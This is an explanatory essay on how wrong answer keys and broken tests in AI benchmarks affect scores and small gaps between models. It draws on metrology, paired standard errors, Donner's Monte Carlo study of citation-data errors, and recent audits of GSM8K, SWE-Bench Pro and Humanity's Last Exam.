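# Label and data errors in AI benchmarks: Monte Carlo margins of error and whether small gaps between models survive them

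## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a way of marking the answers. Researchers run a model on the whole set and report the share it got right. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, often on differences of a point or two. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to measuring sticks and says they also influence the direction of AI research. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and that result started the turn to deep learning.

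Some of the answers a benchmark counts as correct are wrong, some of its questions have no single right answer, and some of its automatic tests reject correct work. These faults are called label errors. If two models' scores differ by 1.6 points and a few per cent of the recorded answers are wrong, it is unclear whether the gap comes from the models or from the errors.

### From answers to a score

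An item is one question or problem. Its answer key is the answer recorded as correct, and a grader compares the model's answer with the key. Suppose an item asks how many days February 2100 will have. The right answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but whoever wrote the key forgot this and entered 29. The grader will then mark 28 wrong and 29 right, and nobody could tell from the final score that the key was wrong.

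An answer key can be wrong, or the question itself can be ambiguous. For example, "How many days does February have?" has two defensible answers, 28 and 29, but the key accepts only one. Programming benchmarks have a similar problem. The grader runs a set of tests on the model's code, and a test may fail working code because a function has a different name from the one in the reference solution, even though the task never specified a name.

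Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and described each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3 per cent used exact matching at least in part, and 17.1 per cent used a second language model as judge.

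Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, describes how a model is scored on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The evaluator puts each question and its four options into a template that tells the model how to reply. A pattern-matching rule finds the chosen letter in the model's reply, and the program compares that letter with the answer key, then averages the results over all the questions. Some evaluators let a model try each item several times. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls each attempt a "trial" and warns that the rule for combining trials, such as taking their mean or a majority vote, affects what the score measures. The arithmetic below assumes one trial per item, marked right or wrong.

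In symbols, let aᵢ be the model's answer to item i, kᵢ the key, and g(aᵢ, kᵢ) the grader's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score on n items is

S = (1/n) Σ g(aᵢ, kᵢ).

### The score as a measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for numbers like S. According to JCGM (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a measurement begins by specifying the measurand, the particular quantity that someone wants to know. Here, the measurand is T, the share of benchmark items that the model answers correctly according to a judge who makes no mistakes. The recorded data are the model's answers and the keys. The measurement model, the formula or procedure that turns these data into the reported value, is the expression for S, including the grader.

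NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines error as the result of a measurement minus the value of the measurand, so the error in a benchmark score is S − T. It rises by 1/n for each wrong answer the grader marks correct and falls by 1/n for each correct answer it marks wrong. Suppose a model scores 360 out of 500, or 72.0 per cent, but because of faulty keys the grader marked 12 correct answers wrong and 3 wrong answers correct. The model really answered 369 items correctly, so T is 73.8 per cent and the error is −1.8 percentage points.

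Someone who sees only the 72.0 doesn't know about the 12 and the 3. Uncertainty describes how widely the values they could reasonably attribute to T are spread, given what they know. JCGM stresses that "error" and "uncertainty" are not synonyms. A result can be almost exactly right by luck and still have a large uncertainty. The opposite case matters more for benchmarks. A result can have a narrow error bar and still be badly wrong, because a systematic effect that nobody has recognised contributes to the error but cannot be included in the evaluation of uncertainty.

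Random error is the difference between one result and the average of endless repeats of the measurement under the same conditions, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a second run on the same items gives somewhat different answers. This random error can be large. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant on so few questions.

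The February item is different because its key is 29 on every run, so every run repeats the fault. For anyone who uses the benchmark, a wrong key is therefore a source of systematic error, even though it began as an accident. JCGM recognizes that what was random in one measurement can become systematic in a later one that uses the first result as an input.

The standard treatment for a recognised systematic error is to correct for it and then account for any uncertainty that remains. For a benchmark, that means fixing the wrong answer keys and recomputing the scores. But often nobody has checked all the keys, and repeated runs don't help estimate how many are wrong. JCGM also accepts uncertainty estimates based on other knowledge, expressed as an assumed probability distribution, and label error requires this kind of estimate. An audit of some of the keys can provide that knowledge, and Monte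 Carlo simulation can propagate the resulting distribution to the score.

Much of the trouble comes from reading leaderboards as if the errors in answer keys were too small to matter. That assumption is safe for an inspector who tests a shop scale with calibrated weights, because the error in the weights is tiny compared with the accuracy the scale needs. It is also reasonable when one model scores 40 and another 80, but much less so when the gap is 1.6 points.

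### Sampling error and data error

The error bars that do appear beside benchmark scores nearly always describe something other than wrong keys. They describe sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on these questions and not on others of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose the items are random draws from a vast unseen population of similar questions, and what one wants is the model's average over that population. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of the score, meaning the typical size of the miss, is

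SE = √(S(1 − S)/n),

and a 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times as wide. At 72.0 per cent on 500 items the standard error is 2.0 points and the margin 3.9 points either way, for sampling error alone. Even this much is rare in print: Bean and colleagues found that 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The formula assumes that items are drawn at random, but few benchmark makers draw them that way. In the same review, 17.1 per cent used random sampling for at least part of their items; others used whatever items were available or selected them by rule. Items may also come in related groups, such as several questions on one passage. For DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The simple formula therefore often understates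 the error, though it remains the usual starting point.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. The second has wider error bars, and NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. T, as defined above, is the first kind of accuracy. A reader who cares only about these 500 items can ignore sampling error, but wrong answer keys remain a problem for both measures.

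In an invented example, a model correctly answers 80 per cent of a certain kind of question. Each benchmark made from such questions has wrong answer keys on 4 per cent of its items, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and the model's mistakes never match a wrong key. The model then gets credit on 96 per cent of the items it answers correctly, so label error lowers its expected score by 3.2 points, from 80 per cent to 76.8 per cent (0.80 × 0.96).

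With 500 items, a typical result is 76.8 with a sampling margin of 3.7 points, so the range from 73.1 to 80.5 still includes the true score. With 5,000 items, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points, and the range from 75.6 to 78.0 no longer includes it. With 50,000 items, the margin is 0.4 points but the label error is still 3.2 points, so adding questions of the same quality has only made the wrong score look more certain.

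"Data noise" and "data error" are easy to confuse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses "data noise" for the variation that comes from the choice of questions, which is sampling error. A data error is a mistake in what someone wrote down, such as a wrong answer key.

### Two models on the same items

A single benchmark score means little without another to compare it with. Some evidence also suggests that model rankings hold up better across datasets than the scores themselves. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to resemble ImageNet only in size, and got the same ranking. Accuracies, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. The main concern is therefore the gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark.

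If model A scores 72.0 per cent and model B scores 70.4 per cent on the same 500 items, the gap of 1.6 points means that A had eight more answers marked correct than B, 360 against 352.

A crude way to put an error bar on the gap is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate tests. The standard error of the gap is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 2.9 points. This ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, so neither had an easier test, and the gap comes only from the questions on which their results differ. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others of similar ability. Their results therefore rise and fall together from question to question, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part of this variation.

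The comparison must therefore go item by item. On most items the grader marks both models right or both wrong, and those items contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the discordant items, on which the grader marks one model right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only A wins and c the number that only B wins. The gap is (b − c)/n, and for right-or-wrong marking Miller's paired standard error comes to

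SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The same lead of eight items can thus be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many discordant items lie behind it.

| Discordant items (A wins – B wins) | Gap | Standard error | 95% margin, sampling error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (8 – 0) | 1.6 points | 0.6 | ±1.1 |
| 40 (24 – 16) | 1.6 points | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| 100 (54 – 46) | 1.6 points | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| Scores treated as separate tests | 1.6 points | 2.9 | ±5.6 |

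The gap is clearly larger than its margin only in the first row. By this formula, a lead of eight is significant at the 95 per cent level if there are at most 16 discordant items. The exact version of the test, which calculates how often fair coin flips would split so unevenly, is better suited to such small counts and puts the limit at 12.

Real pairs of models seldom come near that. Wang measured the noise in more than a hundred thousand pairs across many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score when each question is answered once. For A that is 2.0 points, which corresponds to roughly 100 discordant items out of 500 (the third row of the table). Wang's plot for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 items, follows the rule closely. On a benchmark of this size, sampling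 error alone could explain the gap between a typical pair unless the gap reaches nearly four points, or about 20 items.

Miller calculates how many questions a benchmark needs to detect a given difference between two models. Detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 969 questions, under fairly favourable assumptions (no randomness in the models' answers and a moderate correlation between the two models' answers). By the same formula, a difference of 1.6 points takes about 3,400 questions.

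All of these margins assume that the answer keys are correct. If A answered 29 and B answered 28 on the February 2100 item, the item is discordant and the wrong key counts it for A. Correcting the key would take the item from A and give it to B, narrowing the gap by two. Correcting four such keys out of 500 would erase A's lead of eight. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an older study of ten widely used test sets, estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3 per cent, which would be 16 or 17 keys out of 500. Many of these errors would probably not affect the gap, because both models gave the same answer. Others might have cost A items that it deserved, in which case its real lead could be larger than eight. A reader of the leaderboard can't work out the real gap from the number of wrong keys alone, without knowing which items they affect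 and which model they favoured.

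## How Monte Carlo propagation works, and what it showed for citation data

Metrologists, like readers of a leaderboard, often know roughly how large or how common the errors in their data are, but not which readings are wrong. The JCGM's guide, usually called the GUM, gives a formula for calculating how this uncertainty affects a result, and its first supplement adds a simulation method for cases where the formula fails. Donner (2024), in *Data inaccuracy quantification and uncertainty propagation for bibliometric indicators*, applied the simulation method to citation counts, which evaluators use to compare research groups much as leaderboards compare models.

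### The propagation formula

Suppose a measurement model f turns the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on into a result y. Each input has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), the standard deviation of the values that someone could reasonably attribute to it. The standard uncertainty of the result follows from

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) u(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ. The first sum has one term for each input, and the term is larger if the input is more uncertain or the result depends more heavily on it. The second sum contains the covariances u(xᵢ, xⱼ). A covariance is positive if the errors in two inputs tend to go in the same direction. If the inputs are independent, the covariances are zero and the second sum drops out.

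Leaving out that sum by mistake can understate the uncertainty. In JCGM's example, a laboratory has calibrated each of the ten 1,000-ohm resistors in a chain against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the standard is 0.1 ohms off, all ten calibrations are off by that amount in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the whole chain is 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms, because independent errors partly cancel.

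In a subtraction, a positive covariance reduces the uncertainty. The gap between two models is S_A − S_B, so the derivatives are 1 and −1, and

u²(gap) = u²(S_A) + u²(S_B) − 2u(S_A, S_B).

For the 1.6-point gap with 100 discordant items, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.5, and the last term reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.0.

The formula replaces f with a straight line through the best estimates of the inputs. This is exact for sums and differences, and otherwise a good approximation if f is nearly straight over the range of plausible inputs. Calculating a 95 per cent margin of error also requires knowing the shape of the distribution of y, and the GUM normally assumes a normal distribution or the similar t-distribution.

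Both assumptions can fail for a simple ratio. Suppose a paper has 10 citations, and the average for papers in its field is somewhere between 5 and 15, with every value equally plausible. Dividing the paper's citations by the middle of the range gives a score of 1.0. The formula gives a standard uncertainty of 0.29, which makes the 95 per cent margin 0.43 to 1.57. But a score of 0.43 is impossible, because even a field average of 15 would give 0.67. A field average of 5 would give 2.0, well above the top of the margin.

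Counts with skewed errors cause similar trouble. If a database misses no citations for most papers and a dozen for a few, the true total can't be lower than the recorded one, yet a symmetrical margin may extend below it. Rankings cause even more trouble, because a rank usually stays the same when a score changes slightly, then jumps by a whole place at some point. The derivative is therefore usually zero, and the formula would typically give an uncertainty of zero even for two scores that are almost tied.

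### Simulating the result many times

The Monte Carlo method in Supplement 1 to the GUM, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), does not approximate the measurement model as linear or assume that the result is normally distributed. The analyst still needs knowledge of the measurement to define the quantity of interest, write down the model and choose a probability distribution for each input, but the remaining steps are computation.

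The analyst chooses a number of trials, M. In each trial, the computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, drawing dependent inputs together from a joint distribution. It then puts these values through the measurement model and stores the result. After M trials, the mean of the results is the estimate and their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty. For a 95 per cent margin of error, the analyst sorts the results, cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent, and reports the range that remains.

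For the paper with 10 citations, each trial draws a field average between 5 and 15 and divides 10 by it. The results have a mean of 1.10 and a margin from 0.68 to 1.90. The margin extends much further above 1.0 than below it because a field average below 10 raises the score by more than one equally far above 10 lowers it. When a distribution is this lopsided, OIML also allows the shortest range that holds 95 per cent of the results, which cuts off unequal shares at the two ends.

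The same procedure works for ranks and needs no derivative. The computer draws all the scores, sorts them, records each competitor's rank and repeats. Because ranks and counts are whole numbers, the resulting range may contain somewhat more than 95 per cent of the draws.

The number of trials needed depends on the distribution. OIML advises at least 10,000 divided by the share of results outside the margin, or 200,000 trials for a 95 per cent margin, and notes that a million trials can often be expected to give the width of that margin correctly to one or two digits. If each run of the model takes a long time, OIML accepts 50 or 100 trials, with the results assumed to follow a normal curve. More trials make the computation more exact but don't correct its assumptions. If the analyst assumes that 2 per cent of the records are wrong and the real figure is 6 per cent, even a million trials will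 give a margin based on the wrong error rate.

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the whole set of documents, treats Monte Carlo simulation as the best way to check whether the formula is good enough in a particular case.

### Missed citations in Web of Science

In bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, the recorded data are citation counts and the measurement model is the formula for a score, such as the average number of citations per paper. Donner argues that readers need margins of error to judge whether a difference between scores is reliable. For example, a reader can rely on a 10 per cent difference between two research organisations' scores if data errors make the scores uncertain by about 2 per cent, but not if the uncertainty is 20 per cent.

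The Leiden Manifesto, a widely cited 2015 set of principles for research metrics, already called for this. Its eighth principle, as Donner quotes it, is that information on quantifiable error "should accompany published indicator values", and that producers should at least avoid false precision when the error can't be quantified. Donner found that bibliometric studies hardly ever follow this principle for data errors, and attributes this partly to the lack of an accepted method.

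The method Donner proposes has six steps:

1. Choose which types of data error to include.
2. Check a sample of records by hand, so that each has a correct value beside the recorded one.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the correct value from the recorded value.
4. Use this model to draw likely correct values for every record in a new dataset, many times over.
5. Compute the score from each of the drawn datasets.
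6. Report the distribution of the scores, for example as a median and a 95 per cent range.

Supplement 1 leaves the choice of input distributions to the metrologist's judgement. Donner's hand-checked sample and statistical model supply them from data instead.

The first type of error was the missed citation. Authors often get details such as the year or first page wrong in their reference lists. Web of Science, the database Donner used, links a reference to a paper only when their details agree closely, so it makes few false matches but misses some real citations. For example, for a paper that began on page 517 of the *British Medical Journal* in 1981, it counted 109 exact references and two with a wrong year, but missed another with the same wrong year and several with a wrong or missing page.

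Donner drew a random sample of 372 articles, letters and reviews published between 1980 and 2015 and searched Web of Science for anything that might be a reference to them. The search was deliberately loose and returned 19,132 candidates. A student assistant went through these, and Donner settled the doubtful ones. The database had recorded 6,120 citations to the 372 papers. The search found 255 more, so the database had missed 4 per cent of the total.

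The missing 4 per cent matters mainly because papers lost different shares of their citations. Of the papers, 263 had lost none, 67 had lost one, 20 had lost two, and one had lost 26. The ten papers missing the most accounted for 103 of the 255 missed citations. Papers with more recorded citations tended to have more missing ones, though the correlation was only 0.31.

The second type of error was the wrong document type. Many citation scores include only articles and reviews, so if the database records an article as a letter, the score leaves out the article and all its citations. Donner took the error rates for document types from an earlier study of Web of Science.

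### From a checked sample to new data

To predict how many citations a paper has lost, Donner used a negative binomial regression. With cᵢ for the recorded citations of paper i and oᵢ for the omitted ones, Donner writes it as

oᵢ ~ NegB(ln(cᵢ + 1), θ).

The logarithm of the recorded count is the only predictor. The negative binomial is a distribution for counts, and its parameter θ controls their spread. A Poisson distribution would not fit, because its variance equals its mean, while in Donner's sample the mean number of missed citations is 0.69 and the variance is about six times as large. Adding 1 to cᵢ allows a paper with no recorded citations to have missing ones. An earlier formula by other researchers multiplied the recorded count by an error rate, so such a paper could never have any missing.

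For document types, Donner fitted a categorical regression that uses the recorded type to assign probabilities to the correct type being article, review, letter or other.

Both are Bayesian regressions, which give a distribution of plausible coefficients instead of a single estimate of each, because 372 papers can't determine the coefficients exactly. For each simulated dataset, Donner drew one set of coefficients from this distribution and then used it to draw the errors at random. The spread of the results therefore reflects uncertainty about both which papers had errors and how common errors are in general.

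In a first exercise on single papers, the correct count for a review with 10 recorded citations was still 10 in 1,363 of 2,000 draws, 11 in 323, and as high as 23 in two. A paper recorded as an article was still an article in 1,931 draws, but one recorded as a letter was a letter in only 1,081 and an article in 726.

The same hand-checked sample can be used to simulate either errors or corrections. An analyst with clean data can use a model that predicts recorded values from correct ones to add realistic errors, and so find out how much error it would take to change the result of a comparison. More often the analyst has only the faulty data, and can use a model that predicts correct values from recorded ones to generate many possible error-free versions. Donner considers this second use more practical. For a benchmark, it would mean generating possible corrected versions of the answer keys.

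Each direction needs its own regression because the two probabilities differ. If the database records only 1 in 100 articles as letters, but articles far outnumber letters, a large share of the recorded letters may really be articles.

### A large gap that survives

Donner next invented two research units, A with 40 publications and B with 50, and treated their records as faulty. Keeping only articles and reviews left A with 31 publications and 76 citations, and B with 38 publications and 185 citations.

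The score that matters most in this example is the mean normalised citation score. The analyst divides each paper's citation count by the average for papers of the same type, field and year, then takes the mean over all the unit's papers. A score of 1 is average. On the recorded data, A scored 0.55 and B scored 1.07.

Donner drew 2,000 error-free versions of the data in each of three exercises. Exercise 2 corrected only for missed citations, exercise 3 only for wrong document types, and exercise 4 for both. The table gives the median of the draws, with the 95 per cent range in brackets.

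| Errors included | A: citations | A: normalised score | B: citations | B: normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded data) | 76 | 0.55 | 185 | 1.07 |
| Missed citations | 88 (80–103) | 0.58 (0.53–0.67) | 204 (192–222) | 1.06 (1.00–1.14) |
| Wrong document types | 78 (71–85) | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 185 (168–189) | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) |
| Both | 91 (79–108) | 0.59 (0.53–0.68) | 204 (184–223) | 1.07 (0.98–1.17) |

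With both types of error included, the highest plausible score for A is 0.68 and the lowest for B is 0.98, so B's score is still clearly higher than A's.

A flat correction would not have been enough. Raising A's 76 citations by the 4 per cent from the checked sample would give 79, but the median in exercise 2 is 88. The papers in the sample had an average of 16 recorded citations, while A's have between two and three. Papers with few citations lose a larger share of them than highly cited papers do, though a smaller number. This is also why the correction raises A's total by 16 per cent and B's by only 10. Data errors that look alike for every paper can therefore affect one competitor more than another. Here they favour B, but by far too little to close the gap.

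A's recorded total of 76 is also below the entire range from 80 to 103. Missed citations can only lower a count, so they bias the recorded value downward as well as making it uncertain. Error bars centred on 76 would therefore be too low.

The two ranges are far enough apart to compare by eye. If they overlapped a little, the analyst would have to subtract A's score from B's within each draw and look at the spread of the differences. Both units share reference papers, so an error in the field average moves both scores together, and the separate ranges don't show how much of the uncertainty cancels.

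### Smaller gaps between real research groups

Real research groups are often much closer together than A and B. Donner therefore applied the method to 110 chemistry groups at six universities in one German state, using data from an official evaluation. Together the groups had 3,818 distinct publications. To compute the averages for each field and year, Donner also needed the records of another 860,000 or so papers, and the simulation treated those as faulty too. The size of the dataset limited the simulation to 1,000 draws, far fewer than OIML advises, but Donner judged the results stable, and the margins are wide enough that their second digit hardly matters.

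Donner calculated a relative uncertainty for each figure by dividing the width of its 95 per cent range by the median. This averaged about 6 per cent for the number of publications, 18 per cent for citations and 23 per cent for the normalised score. These are full widths, so 23 per cent means roughly 11 or 12 per cent either way.

By Donner's standard, a 10 per cent difference between two typical groups is therefore not reliable. If the two groups' errors are independent and the margins roughly symmetrical, the margin for the difference is roughly √2 times the margin for one score, or about 16 per cent. Two typical groups would have to differ by about that much before these two types of data error could no longer fully explain the difference.

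Individual groups varied widely around these averages. The group with the most publications had 257 on record, with a range of 250 to 257. The group with the fewest citations had 10, with a range of 10 to 17, and the group with the most had 8,239, with a range of 7,219 to 8,490. The most uncertain normalised score had a best estimate of 1.6 and a range of 1.3 to 2.5, which extends three times as far above the estimate as below it. Groups with fewer publications generally had more uncertain normalised scores, but a few groups with hundreds of papers had relative uncertainties of around 80 per cent. The score is sensitive to a handful of very highly cited papers, which may explain some of these cases.

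Such variation is a problem for any fixed threshold. Leydesdorff (2012), in *Does the specification of uncertainty hurt the progress of scientometrics?*, recalls that CWTS, a bibliometrics centre in Leiden, used to count a score as significant if it differed by 0.2 from the world average of 1.0. The justification was the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values tends towards a normal distribution. Leydesdorff objected that the theorem is invalid for the finite, skewed sets of citation counts in real evaluations. The theorem does allow skewed values, but it describes what happens as the number of values grows without limit, and in a set of thirty papers one highly cited paper can still dominate the average. Donner's results raise a separate objection, because the two types of data error alone would give a score near 1.0 a margin of error of more than 0.1 either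 way for a typical group and about 0.4 for the worst group, twice the threshold.

### What larger samples cure

These groups are all small, and the errors might average out in larger units. Donner tested this with simulations that work in the other direction, starting from invented error-free data and adding both types of error. In exercise A3, unit A had 20 publications and unit B had 30. In exercise A4, each had a hundred times as many. The results for unit A were:

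| Unit A | Error-free value | Median with simulated errors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 publications: citations | 122 | 98 | 38–115 |
| 20 publications: normalised score | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.36–1.15 |
| 2,000 publications: citations | 12,813 | 9,009 | 8,273–9,725 |
| 2,000 publications: normalised score | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.87 |

The range for the normalised score shrank from 0.79 to 0.07 in the larger version. This is about what one would expect when the number of independent errors grows a hundredfold, since the spread of an average falls with the square root of the number of values. With 20 and 30 publications, the ranges for A and B overlapped, so errors could have hidden the gap between them. In the larger version, B's range was 1.15 to 1.22, well outside A's.

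The simulated citation total has a narrower range relative to its size, but the whole range is still far below the correct value of 12,813, and the median is 30 per cent too low. Adding publications narrows the relative range without correcting the total, just as adding questions of the same quality to a benchmark doesn't reduce the share of wrong answer keys.

The normalised score is a ratio, so most of the shift cancels. The simulated errors remove citations from both unit A and the reference papers, which lowers the unit's citations and the field average together. This works only if the errors are equally common in both. If the database missed a larger share of citations to one group's papers than to other papers in its field, the group's score would be too low, and including more papers would not correct it.

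The size of the shift in A4 is doubtful. The added errors cut the number of articles and reviews by about a quarter, from 1,472 to about 1,090. Exercise 3 worked in the opposite direction, and correcting the document types raised A's count only from 31 to 32. If the database really lost a quarter of all articles and reviews, the correction should have been much larger, so at least one of the two document-type models probably has the wrong error rate. The way records were chosen for the hand-checked sample may be the cause. If the checkers had picked equal numbers of recorded letters and recorded articles, for example, they could have estimated correctly how often a recorded letter is really an article. But rare types would be overrepresented, so the sample would greatly exaggerate how often an article is recorded as a letter. The 30 per cent loss of citations is therefore a poor guide to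 the real errors in Web of Science, although a smaller shift would also persist in large samples.

### Why resampling does not measure data error

None of Donner's margins includes sampling error, because the score for the chemistry groups doesn't have to generalise beyond the papers they submitted. The evaluation covers all of those papers, but each count can still be wrong.

Waltman and colleagues had already introduced another kind of interval for such scores, the "stability interval", in 2012 for the Leiden Ranking of universities. As Donner describes the method, a computer draws a random sample from a unit's papers, equal in number to the full set. It draws with replacement, so some papers appear several times and others not at all. It then computes the score, repeats both steps many times and reports the middle 95 per cent of the results. Statisticians call this resampling a bootstrap.

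Two invented groups of ten papers show how far a stability interval can differ from a margin for data error. In the first group, nine papers have no citations and one has 100. A resample leaves out the cited paper about 35 per cent of the time and includes it twice or more about 26 per cent of the time, so the average can be anywhere from 0 to 20 or more, and the stability interval is very wide. The margin for data error is zero because every count is correct. In the second group, each paper has 5 recorded citations, but the database may have missed some. Every resample gives an average of exactly 5, so the stability interval has no width, although the true average may well be 6.

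Donner also objects in principle to using the bootstrap here, because it is meant for random samples from a larger population, whereas the data usually include all of a research group's papers. Resampling treats each paper as one the group might have produced twice or never, although the group produced it once. Donner grants that stability intervals are still useful in practice, because they quickly show which scores depend on a few unusual papers.

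The bibliometrician Jesper Schneider had already argued against significance tests in research evaluation, partly because they assume imaginary populations and also, by Leydesdorff's account, because statistics lend false legitimacy to decisions. Leydesdorff replied that stating uncertainty can also open a debate, and that readers should mistrust indicators printed with three decimals and no error bars. Donner's approach largely avoids the statistical dispute, because a margin for data error requires a random sample of records to check, but the papers under evaluation need not be a sample of anything. Many benchmark users, however, do treat the items as a sample of similar questions, so they have to deal with both sampling uncertainty and data error.

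### How far the margins can be trusted

Donner checked citations only in Web of Science, as it stood in spring 2015. The error rates don't apply to other databases, or even to Web of Science once its owners have substantially changed the matching procedure. The sample also contained few highly cited papers, so the model is least reliable for the papers that influence an average most.

The margins account for two types of error, and Donner lists many others: papers credited to the wrong institution, duplicate records, missing records, references in the printed paper that the database omits, and "phantom" citations, which are in the database but not in the citing paper. Including more of these errors would widen the margins, so Donner thinks the published margins are probably too narrow. Including phantom citations would also extend the margins downwards, because the citation model can only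 add to a count.

Another limit is that recorded citations are the only predictor of missed ones. Donner names other predictors that probably matter, including field, year, language and journal. Earlier studies found that mismatches cluster in particular journals, such as those with unusual page numbering, and among authors with complex names. Donner expects that adding such predictors would change the results only slightly.

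That may be right for a whole database, but it is less convincing for a single research group. The model draws each paper's missed citations independently, given its recorded count, even for papers in the same journal. The errors then largely cancel for a group with many papers. But if the group publishes mostly in one journal that the database handles badly, its papers will lose citations together, like the ten resistors calibrated against one faulty standard. JCGM warns that leaving out such dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions. In the resistor example, leaving them out made the uncertainty too small by a factor of three.

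## How common label errors are, and how far audits can be trusted

Donner's margins depended on 372 papers whose citations an assistant had checked by hand. The equivalent for a benchmark is an audit, in which people or models recheck the questions, answer keys or tests to estimate how common label errors are. Recent audits report error rates from a few per cent to about a third. Benchmarks do differ that much in quality, but auditors also differ in what they count as an error and which items they check.

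### Kinds of label error

The simplest label error is a wrong answer key. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Sasha scores 14 points in her first basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. Sasha's total is 14 + 4 = 18, but the key is 14. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found this item, and several of those below, by looking for questions on which strong models disagree with the key.

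Other questions have more than one defensible answer. In another GSM8K problem, James hires a carriage for four hours and gets one of them free. The first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". James pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105 if the price doubles every hour, or 15 + 30 + 30 = $75 if every later hour costs twice as much as the first. The answer key lists only $75, but 107 of 134 models answered $105.

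An answer key can also go out of date, for instance when doctors revise a treatment guideline after someone writes an exam question about it. This seems to be rare. In an audit of medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 2 outdated keys and 39 ambiguous or flawed questions among 445 on which leading models disagreed.

Some questions are unanswerable. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in total in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the answer key has 150 because the reference solution has Nancy eating only one apple a day. In a multiple-choice version of the problem, 240 isn't among the options.

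Programming benchmarks also have tests that require something the task never stated. Some in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks from real software projects, require the exact class names the original programmers used. Other tests are too weak. Land and Bikel found a solution to one JavaScript task that passed the tests even though it returned only the second of the two counts the task asked for. RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, then recorded this faulty code as the better of two solutions.

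### What recent audits found

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then ran each flagged task's tests and inspected the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 per cent.

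Models can pass some broken tasks, so an error rate of 30 per cent doesn't limit scores to 70 per cent. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks and failed about 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, such a model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents identified as broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code from its training data.

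For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, estimates of the error rate depend heavily on what counts as an error. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify a question's solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, though they also ran a bug bounty and a later audit. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with the published literature and judged about 29 per cent of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

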